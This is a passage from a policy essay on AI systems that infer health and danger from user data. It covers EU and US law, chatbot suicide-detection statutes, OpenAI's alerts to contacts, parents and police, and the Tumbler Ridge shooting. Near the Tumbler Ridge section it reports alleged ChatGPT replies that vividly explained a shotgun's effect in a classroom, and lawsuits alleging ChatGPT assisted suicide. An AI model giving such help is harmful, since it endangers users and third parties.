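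The difficulty was that Article 9 refers to data "revealing" a person's politics or religion but data "concerning" their health or sex life, and "concerning" could suggest a closer connection. According to Wiggin, a British law firm, the court rejected that distinction because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others and would not fit the GDPR as a whole. The court also found that the Lithuanian law did not properly balance transparency and privacy.

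*What is in a name?*, by lawyers at Bird & Bird, argues that the court could have ruled differently, because a name like Max or Alex does not concern anybody's sexual orientation. It only suggests the partner's gender, from which a reader can infer the orientation. This is a reasonable reading of "concern", but it would make less difference to ambient inference than it seems to. A stored note that a customer is probably pregnant concerns her health on either reading. The ruling matters most for data such as shopping records or chat messages, from which a company could draw that conclusion but has not.

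Taken literally, that covers an enormous amount of data, since almost any long chat history reveals something about the user's health. Mondaq, a legal news service, expects that many more activities will have to meet Article 9's requirements, particularly its consent requirement.

The same court broadened the protection in two later rulings. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it, so a false positive is sensitive data too. In 2024 it held that a customer's online pharmacy order for medicine is health data even if the medicine may be for somebody else. A chatbot user who asks about lithium because her sister takes it is in much the same position as that customer.

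### The proposed changes to Article 9

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, which would have undone most of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that limit before publication and proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI systems.

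Under this exception, a company would have to try to keep sensitive data out of its system and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to stop the data from affecting the system's output or reaching anyone else. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* says the exception covers "incidental or residual" sensitive data and notes a request to clarify its scope. The exception would help a developer whose training data contain stray medical details, but it would be hard to use for a depression detector, because such a system exists to produce the sensitive inference.

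In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, Latvia objected to giving one technology its own exception, warning that this could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies and fragment the law. By March 2026 the member states' draft had dropped several of the Commission's other proposed changes, including a new definition of personal data, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed their removal.

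On 7 May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed on the part of the package that amends the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). They had not reached political agreement on the GDPR part by mid-2026, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026). Until the EU adopts a new text, Article 9 of the GDPR applies as the court has interpreted it.

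### Emotions inferred from faces, voices and typing

The AI Act, a separate EU law, restricts certain inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. Since February 2025 it has contained two relevant bans:

- Nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use AI to sort individuals by their biometric data in order to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

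The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the medical exception to uses such as therapy. They list a system for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains banned. Outside workplaces and schools, the law permits emotion recognition but requires whoever uses it to tell the people exposed to it.

The guidelines also count inferring emotion from keystrokes as biometric, but not inferring it from the words typed. A European school therefore may not measure pupils' typing rhythm to find out who is miserable, but this ban would not stop it from scanning their essays, as Gaggle does in America. The GDPR would still apply. The second ban doesn't cover health, so Article 9 of the GDPR covers the keyboard that infers possible Parkinson's disease.

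### Inferred health data in Washington State

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers businesses that the main American health privacy law leaves out. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that a business derives from non-health information, by machine learning or any other means, and uses to link a person to a health condition. The state attorney general's guidance gives Target's pregnancy score as an example.

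A business needs a person's consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for a product or service the person has requested. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can have their data deleted, and the attorney general and individuals can sue. Target could still have mailed coupons to a customer who joined the registry and consented, but it would have needed consent to compute the score for everyone else.

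### What New York and California require of chatbots

New York passed the first of the laws that require detection, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). It took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal conversation. The operator of such a system must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the user expresses, and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 helpline. Any penalties go into a state fund for suicide prevention.

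The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026. It covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm".

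Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets them beside California's. The main differences among the four states are these:

| | New York | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Standard for detection | "reasonable efforts" | "evidence-based methods" | "evidence-based methods" | "reasonable methods" |
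| Figures to report each year | none | referrals, to the state from July 2027 | referrals, to the public | referrals, to the public |
| Who can sue | attorney general | injured users | injured users | attorney general and injured users |
| Penalty | up to $15,000 a day | actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | as in California | under the state's consumer protection law |

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also requires "additional intervention", which it does not explain, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the helpline's details. Washington's law also covers eating disorders, and Gluck asks how operators will tell harmful messages from ordinary ones about health. From January, a company in Washington will have to detect signs of suicidal thinking under one state law and treat the result as protected health data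 under another. It could argue that detection is necessary for the service the user requested, since it cannot legally offer that service without detection.

By September 2026 twelve states had such laws, all requiring operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Some also cover severe emotional crises or violence towards others. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the other states as Hawaii, whose law is already in effect, and Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island, whose laws begin in 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 28 October New York added a law against "unsafe" features in chatbots for children, such as flattery or encouraging secrecy.

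Which products these laws cover depends on how they define a companion. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write the rules so that some of their key products are exempt. Oregon's definition requires all three features in New York's, so a general assistant that never asks unprompted questions about feelings could fall outside it. Gluck thinks California's broader definition may cover tutors and multipurpose assistants.

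### Adam's Law and messages from children

In September 2026 California added stricter rules for users under 18, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. He had received tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

From July 2027, a chatbot operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child in serious danger, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the final text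 lets them provide the helpline connection instead.

After notifying a parent, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the child's account during that time. It must also keep them if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The same law requires the chatbot's memory of past conversations to be off by default. The company may therefore have to store a fifteen-year-old's conversations until she is an adult, even though the chatbot does not remember them. Parents and prosecutors may need this record to find out what the chatbot told her, but the law does not require the company to check whether the alert was right before storing the conversations.

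Adam's Law also forbids a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child's mental health unless it is a regulated medical device. An operator must therefore judge whether a child is in imminent danger without letting the chatbot suggest that the child has depression. An operator can do both, but a chatbot that asks several questions about a child's mood to assess the danger may come close to breaking the ban on diagnosis.

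The penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue for actual harm.

### The same messages in Paris and Los Angeles

Suppose an adult in Paris and another in Los Angeles each spend an evening talking to a companion chatbot. Each mentions having found a new home for the cat, having paid the last bills, and not being a burden to anyone after Friday. Neither mentions dying. The operator's position is roughly this:

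| | Paris | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| May it infer a risk of suicide? | Only with explicit consent or under another exception in Article 9 | Yes |
| What must it do? | No specific duty to look for the risk, but possibly a duty to help once it knows of the danger | Refer the user to a crisis service, if these hints count as expressing suicidal thoughts |
| What may it keep? | Only what a lawful purpose requires, for no longer than that purpose lasts | What is reasonably necessary for a purpose it has disclosed; its yearly report contains no names |

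In Los Angeles, the operator's duty depends on the meaning of "expresses", which the statute does not define. If the word covers only plain statements, the user has not expressed a suicidal thought and the operator has no duty to respond. A broader reading would include indirect expression, since people often express such thoughts that way and the requirement to measure suicidal ideation would have little purpose if only plain statements counted. A cautious company would show the helpline number anyway, because showing it takes almost no effort and omitting it could lead to a lawsuit.

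To find such messages, the company may have to analyse every user's conversations and keep sensitive information about some users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this could conflict with the company's existing privacy obligations.

In Paris the harder problem is finding a lawful basis for the inference. Article 9 has an exception for protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. One could argue that a suicidal crisis takes away that capacity, though a person who writes clearly about bills and a cat seems able to answer a question about consent. Even if the crisis does take it away, the exception would more easily cover responding to a known emergency than routinely analysing everyone's messages to detect one. The exception for medical care requires a professional bound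 by secrecy, and the exception for information the user has made public doesn't cover a private chat.

That leaves explicit consent, which the operator could request when the user signs up. People who refuse would go without the check, and Toomey objected to an opt-in system at Facebook because such people may be at greatest risk.

Under a strict reading of Article 9, a language model might also need a user's explicit consent to respond gently to a message because it sounds desperate, since the model has in some sense processed information about the user's mental health. This would be an odd result, because a reply that missed the user's distress would need no such consent. A sensible regulator would probably distinguish between responding to what someone has just written and giving them a risk score, but the ruling on partners' names does not.

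French criminal law, by contrast, gives operators some reason to act on signs that a user is in danger. Anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, when they could do so without risk, can be imprisoned for up to five years. The offence requires knowledge of the danger. An employee who had read the messages might have that knowledge, but it is doubtful that a company has it merely because its software produced a score. The operator can avoid most of these problems by showing France's suicide prevention number, 3114, to all users all the time, which requires no inference about anyone.

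### Whether legislatures asked for evidence

Doctors can screen for suicide risk by asking patients directly. The US Preventive Services Task Force reviewed the evidence for this screening in children and adolescents in 2022 and in adults in 2023, and both times found too little to recommend for or against it. State legislatures then required companies to detect suicidal thoughts in chat messages, which is harder.

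The New York, California, Oregon and Washington laws set no minimum sensitivity or specificity and don't require a trial showing that detection helps users. Tobey and colleagues describe no such requirement in the other eight states. California's and Oregon's laws come closest with the phrase "evidence-based methods", which neither defines. Hawaii's law also uses the phrase.

The phrase could still matter in court. The best-tested ways to measure suicidal ideation are structured questions that a person answers, such as those in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. A company that followed this evidence would have its chatbot ask the user in Los Angeles directly whether they were thinking of suicide. Asking is a better response to a hint than silently scoring the user's risk, and the company would also learn whether its guess was right.

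The required reports will reveal little about accuracy, because they give only the number of referrals. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users have suicidal thoughts. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would refer 900 of them and 9,990 other people. If the company loosened the cut-off so that sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 95%, the detector would refer 950 of them and 49,950 others. The reported total would rise from 10,890 to 50,900, but only 50 of the additional referrals would be for people with suicidal thoughts. A regulator who saw only the totals could wrongly conclude that the detector was finding far more people at risk, or that far more users had become suicidal.

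Companies have a reason to loosen the cut-off, because they risk a lawsuit if they miss someone but usually risk nothing if they refer a healthy person. An earlier version of California's first law would have produced somewhat better information. A California Legislature analysis describes a requirement to report how often operators detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. A California Assembly analysis describes a requirement for regular independent audits with published summaries. The final text includes neither requirement.

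Adam's Law brings audits back for chatbots that children use. By 2029 an independent auditor must describe how an operator has reduced the risks to children and how it tested whether those measures work. This is the strongest evidence requirement in any of these laws, but the operator chooses the tests and the law sets no minimum result. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

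Legislators could reply that they were regulating a product, not setting up a screening programme. The findings in the Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) concern chatbots that encourage emotional dependency or reinforce thoughts of self-harm. A chatbot can make a suicidal user worse, whereas a watch cannot raise its wearer's blood pressure. To avoid doing that harm, the chatbot has to recognise the danger, and requiring detection for that purpose is reasonable even before anyone has run a trial. A referral is also about the mildest response available. A healthy person who sees a helpline number can ignore it, so even a detector that is wrong nine times in ten does little harm.

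The reply is weaker when the law attaches heavier consequences to the same detection. A message to a parent reveals something the child may have had reason to hide, as the school alerts did, and a false alarm can stay on record for three years. Lawmakers could require evidence in proportion to the consequences. They could rely on common sense for showing a helpline number, but require a published test against clinicians' assessments before a company contacts anyone other than the user.

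## ChatGPT's alerts to relatives and police

OpenAI already contacts people other than the user in some cases. If someone tells ChatGPT that they are thinking of suicide, the company may alert a parent, or a friend the user has named. It may contact the police if someone seems about to attack other people. OpenAI appears to have published no test comparing its alerts with clinicians' assessments.

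### From detection to an alert

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for planned violence, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) covers self-harm in adults. Both processes start with software and then involve a person:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models.
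2. Trained reviewers read what the software has flagged. In cases of possible violence they also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because software can pick up an alarming phrase without grasping what the writer meant.
3. The reviewers dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it on. If they find a serious breach of the rules on violence, OpenAI closes the account. The most worrying cases get a longer investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
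4. If the case meets its criteria, OpenAI tells somebody else.

Who hears about it depends on the kind of danger and on what the user has set up:

| What the conversation suggests | Who may hear about it |
|---|---|
| Self-harm, any user | Nobody else, but ChatGPT offers crisis resources such as a helpline |
| Acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parent |
| Serious risk of self-harm in an adult who has named a contact | The contact |
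| Imminent and credible danger to other people | The police |

As of September 2025, OpenAI did not call the police about people who might harm themselves, citing their privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Facebook made the opposite choice. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, recommend OpenAI's approach. They point out that suicide is not a crime in most countries, and that people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians when they fear forced treatment. But under this approach, if a suicidal user has no linked parent or named contact, nobody outside the conversation learns of the danger, however plainly the user describes it.

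### How many users show signs of a crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and poor judgement). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

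OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If these percentages still held, about 630,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million wrote about planning or intending suicide. The estimates are based on what people wrote, so they leave out anyone who is suicidal but does not mention it.

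OpenAI admits in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of dangerous conversations. It compares this to testing for a rare disease.

OpenAI gives no sensitivity or specificity, but an example shows how much they matter. Assume that 0.15% of users really are planning or intending suicide, and that the software flags 90% of them. In a million users it would find 1,350 of 1,500. The number of false flags then depends on the specificity:

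| Assumed specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

OpenAI's estimate is a clue to which row is realistic. A system with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none of them were suicidal, more than six times the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. Either the software it used for the estimate was far more specific than that, or OpenAI corrected the raw count, perhaps by having people check a sample. The company also warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers substantially, so the base rate is uncertain too.

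### What a human reviewer adds

A human reviewer works as a second test. If the software has 99% specificity, and reviewers confirm 90% of its correct flags and dismiss 90% of its false ones, they would pass on 1,215 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, raising the share that is correct from 12% to 55%. They would also dismiss correct flags for 135 people.

Real reviewers probably improve the result less than this, because they read the same words as the software. A cuff can catch a watch's mistakes because it measures blood pressure in a different way. A convincing scene from a novel may fool both the software and the reviewer, who cannot phone the writer to ask. Experts also disagree about such conversations. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Because they were rating replies, this is only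 indirect evidence that deciding who is in danger is also difficult.

Reviewing every flag would also take about 4,400 full-time staff, assuming 99.9% specificity, at which 900 million users would produce about 2.1 million flags a week, and five minutes per flag. OpenAI says a small team reviews the cases for its Trusted Contact feature. A small team can do this because it reads only the conversations of people who have named a contact, and perhaps also because the software uses a stricter cut-off for alerts than for showing a helpline number. A stricter cut-off would miss more people, and OpenAI has not published how many.

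### A contact chosen in advance

Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026, lets an adult name one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then assess the case, which OpenAI aims to have them do in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no chat details or transcript.

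The warning gives users a chance to act before OpenAI messages their contact. The woman in Ohio had no such chance when Facebook called the police about her post. Someone who has pasted in song lyrics can say so, and someone in trouble can phone the friend first. The warning also gives a person who is determined to die time to remove the contact, since users can do that at any time. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement whether an alert already under review would still go out.

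Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact then cannot judge how urgent the situation is. They may not know whether to leave work immediately or ring in the evening. Unlike the software or the reviewer, however, they can ask the person how they are. This quick second check by somebody who knows the user limits the harm of a false alarm. Even if almost half the alerts were wrong, a false one would usually lead to an awkward phone call between friends.

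Choosing a contact in advance solves part of the consent problem. People in crisis may be unable to think clearly when asked, or may refuse for the same reason they need help. Someone who names their sister beforehand can consider calmly whether they would want her to know. They can pick the person least likely to panic, and they know roughly what that person will be told. The sister has also agreed to be contacted, whereas Facebook's calls involved police officers who knew nothing about the user.

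However, the user has consented only to the alert, not to the monitoring. OpenAI does not describe its monitoring as limited to people who have named a contact, so refusing the feature does not stop the software from checking for signs of danger. Users also can't properly weigh the risk of a false alarm, because OpenAI tells them that a notification may not always reflect what someone is going through but not how often notifications are wrong.

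Several groups get no benefit from the feature:

- **People with nobody to name.** Isolation is common among people who are suicidal, and OpenAI itself presents social connection as one of the most important protections.
- **People who do not expect a crisis.** Somebody who has never been depressed has little reason to look for the setting.
- **People who do not want anyone to intervene.** As Toomey warned about Facebook, they may be at the greatest risk.
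- **People who chose badly.** A partner who seemed trustworthy in May may be the cause of the distress by November, and the user has to remember to remove them.

OpenAI could reach more of the second group by offering the choice to everyone when they open an account. The offer would reveal nothing about a user's condition because it would not depend on any inference about them.

### Alerts to parents

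Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's have been able to receive alerts about self-harm. They cannot read the conversations, and OpenAI says it passes on only what they need to keep the teenager safe. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In August, the company announced additional notifications about eating disorders.

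The main difference from Trusted Contact is that the alert goes to a parent rather than somebody the user has picked. That is easier to justify for a child of thirteen than for an adult, since parents are responsible for their children and a child may not recognise the danger. But some teenagers are distressed because of their parents. In Durham, a self-harm alert from school software exposed a student to an unsupportive family. An alert from ChatGPT could start the same kind of conversation at home, even without a transcript. Trusted Contact warns adults before it sends an alert, but OpenAI's April description of the parental alerts mentions no such warning for teenagers. Letting older teenagers nominate a second adult, such as an aunt, would help those who cannot safely turn to a parent.

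An independent test found that the alerts often do not arrive. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects, so the Institute suspects that the system relies on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager says.

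The lack of alerts is unlikely to be chance, even though the test used only twelve accounts. If the system caught even a quarter of such cases, all twelve would go without an alert only about 3% of the time. The test shows that the alerts are unreliable on new accounts, but it doesn't measure how often they miss real teenagers, most of whom have used ChatGPT for longer. There may also have been no alerts because reviewers took brand-new accounts full of alarming statements for tests. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses, but says that it alone controls what it publishes.

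OpenAI may have good reasons for taking history into account. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes efforts to recognise danger that builds up through subtle signs, and waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms. But a parent who has linked the accounts would reasonably expect an alert the first time a child makes an explicit statement. If none comes, the parent may conclude that all is well, as a watch owner may when the watch gives no alert.

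OpenAI has published very little about how many people use either kind of alert. In February 2026 it reported "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, but gave no number. It seems to have published no figures for enrolment, alerts or outcomes for Trusted Contact. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, but does not include the number of alerts to parents or contacts.

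OpenAI could collect better data without much difficulty by sending each contact a one-question survey a week after the alert, asking whether the person had been in danger. Some contacts would not answer and others would not know, but the replies would give the first estimate of how often these alerts are right.

### The warning that OpenAI did not pass on

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user who had been discussing gun violence. Reviewers banned the account but did not alert the police or anyone else. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, later explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a report to the police.

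On 10 February 2026 the owner of the account, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it has a system for detecting banned users who return.

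This was a false negative. As Cheon and colleagues point out, automated detection had already flagged her account and staff had reviewed it, so the outcome depended on how much evidence OpenAI required before it called the police. The ban may have made matters worse in one respect, because OpenAI could no longer monitor an account that its staff already knew was worrying, while she kept using ChatGPT through another.

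O'Leary writes that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria some months earlier. A report still requires an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers may now find one even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. She says OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

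Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police might have visited, found no grounds to act and left. Outsiders also can't easily judge how clear the warning was. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She said she was shocked by a September press article that described alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT vividly explained how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*).

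### The case against a lower threshold

Reviewers see many people who write about violence, and almost none of them go on to kill anyone, so it is harder to tell whom to report to the police before a massacre than after one. Suppose that 100 of a billion users are preparing a killing and that the software finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one user in 10,000, it will flag about 100,000 other people, and fewer than one flag in a thousand will be correct. The reviewers would have to dismiss nearly all of the false flags while keeping the 90 correct ones.

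What happens to the others depends on the police. In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and that deputies arrested her at home. Prosecutors can punish a written threat even if nobody intended to carry it out. Cheon and colleagues note that some threat laws assume the threat reached another person, or could have, so courts may have to decide whether words typed only to an AI count. According to a news headline they cite, the woman claimed to have used Claude as a diary.

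A Brazilian case shows how long the consequences of an alert can last. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

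Either arrest may have prevented a killing, and saving a child's life would justify many unnecessary police visits, but 54 days in custody is much more serious than a visit. The chatbot's missing replies also matter, because a user's message can mean something different if the chatbot had just suggested a story or role play.

People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect to be reported. Cheon and colleagues cite evidence that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after the 2013 leaks about American surveillance. The comparison is loose, since reading an encyclopedia is different from admitting to a violent thought. If the effect carries over to chatbots, some of the people who stop confiding will be ones a calm reply might have talked out of violence.

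Cheon and colleagues want companies to report only imminent threats to an identifiable target, with one narrow exception. If a conversation shows concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, the company could report it even without a known date or target, but only if a human reviewer has confirmed both an intention to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. In other cases, they suggest warnings, account restrictions and advice on where to find counselling. They fear that OpenAI's more flexible rule allows it to report people for what they might do rather than for plans they have revealed.

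Their rule is better than either of OpenAI's because it ties a report to facts a reviewer can point to. It would have led to a report on the Tumbler Ridge account only if the conversations in June 2025 described such preparations, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether they did. Users should be able to read whatever rule a company adopts. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and found that no company stated which facts would lead it to report a user, and none promised to tell users afterwards.

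Of the six companies, OpenAI disclosed the most. Only OpenAI limited reports to cases of imminent danger to other people and said that humans make the decision. However, its privacy policy allows it to share data with governments for broader purposes, such as protecting property, and does not specify whether those terms or the narrower limit takes precedence. Google and xAI reserve a right to disclose information but do not mention the police. Publishing the conditions for a report would do little to help people planning an attack, since they already know that buying a gun looks suspicious.

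OpenAI made over 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that is roughly one report for every five million users, and even the looser threshold is strict. OpenAI says the reports help disrupt violent plots, and it cites two news stories as support, one about the Brazilian farmer. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many reports led to arrests or charges.

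OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates. The most informative figure would be the share of alerts to police in which investigators found preparations for violence beyond the conversation. OpenAI would need police cooperation to collect this figure, and might get it more easily now that it is setting up direct contacts with Canadian police.

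### A therapist's duty and a company's

Therapists have faced the same dilemma for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors asked the campus police to detain him. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her.

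Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists owe a duty to the potential victim as well as to the patient. If a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit therapists to break confidentiality but do not require them to. The other four recognise no such duty.

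Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts could extend a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. A company may be the only one to know about a danger, as Poddar's therapists were. A chatbot company usually hasn't promised its users the confidentiality that a therapist breaks by warning a victim. Lior considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case, because the software had flagged the account and people had read it.

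There are important differences, some of which Lior acknowledges:

- **Knowledge of the person.** A therapist has met the patient and can ask what they meant, yet even therapists struggle to predict violence. A reviewer knows only what someone typed.
- **An identifiable victim.** Poddar named the woman he wanted to kill. Many violent conversations name nobody, so the company has no one to warn except the police.
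- **Numbers.** A therapist has a limited caseload. A company that watches hundreds of millions of people will raise far more false alarms under the same rule.
- **Incentives.** A company that is liable for what it knows might choose to know less, and stop monitoring. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, and the state laws on companion chatbots already prevent some companies from ignoring signs of suicide.

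Weak legal confidentiality for chatbot conversations makes a duty to report easier to impose, but it does not reduce the harm to users. They may confide in a chatbot because the conversation feels private, and a report exposes them just as much whether or not the law protects what they wrote.

The Tarasoff rule would also be narrower than many people assume if courts applied it faithfully. OpenAI has not said that the Tumbler Ridge account named a victim. If it did not, even a therapist in California might have had no duty to report it. Poddar's therapists did tell the police, but Tarasoff was still killed. If companies could meet their duty by forwarding a conversation to an overstretched police force, the duty would do more to shield them from lawsuits than to prevent violence.

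Lior suggests that the duty might also cover users who are a danger to themselves, possibly through an emergency contact. The example is a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and the company never restricted it. "Sensitive content" could cover much besides suicide, but if the complaint is accurate, that many flags in five weeks would be a strong reason for somebody to read the conversation.

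### Lawsuits and the pressure to report

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge conversations, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The parents of two girls have brought a similar claim in British Columbia, Law360 Canada reports. These claims may be hard to win. Colin Doyle, a law professor at Loyola in Los Angeles quoted by LMU Newsroom, says the legal system generally disfavours holding a company responsible for the independent actions of others.

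Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Their complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. When OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, it faced a string of lawsuits over young people's deaths and injuries, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

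These cases push companies to act on weaker evidence, whether or not that saves lives. A company that ignores a flagged conversation before a killing can expect lawsuits from the victims' families, a hostile government and front-page coverage. Someone it reports by mistake may lose a job or spend weeks in custody, but is much less likely to sue and may never learn where the police got the conversation.

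California dealt with a similar problem for therapists by defining their duty, which they meet under current law by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police. A law for chatbots could likewise protect a company that followed published criteria and had a trained person make the decision, even if a user it did not report later hurt someone. In return, the law could require the company to tell users, after the danger has passed, that it reported them, so that anyone reported by mistake could challenge the decision.

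## What Claude and ChatGPT say when they notice signs of illness

Most conversations in which a user writes something strange or desperate never lead to an alert, and the only response is the assistant's next message. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for that message.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

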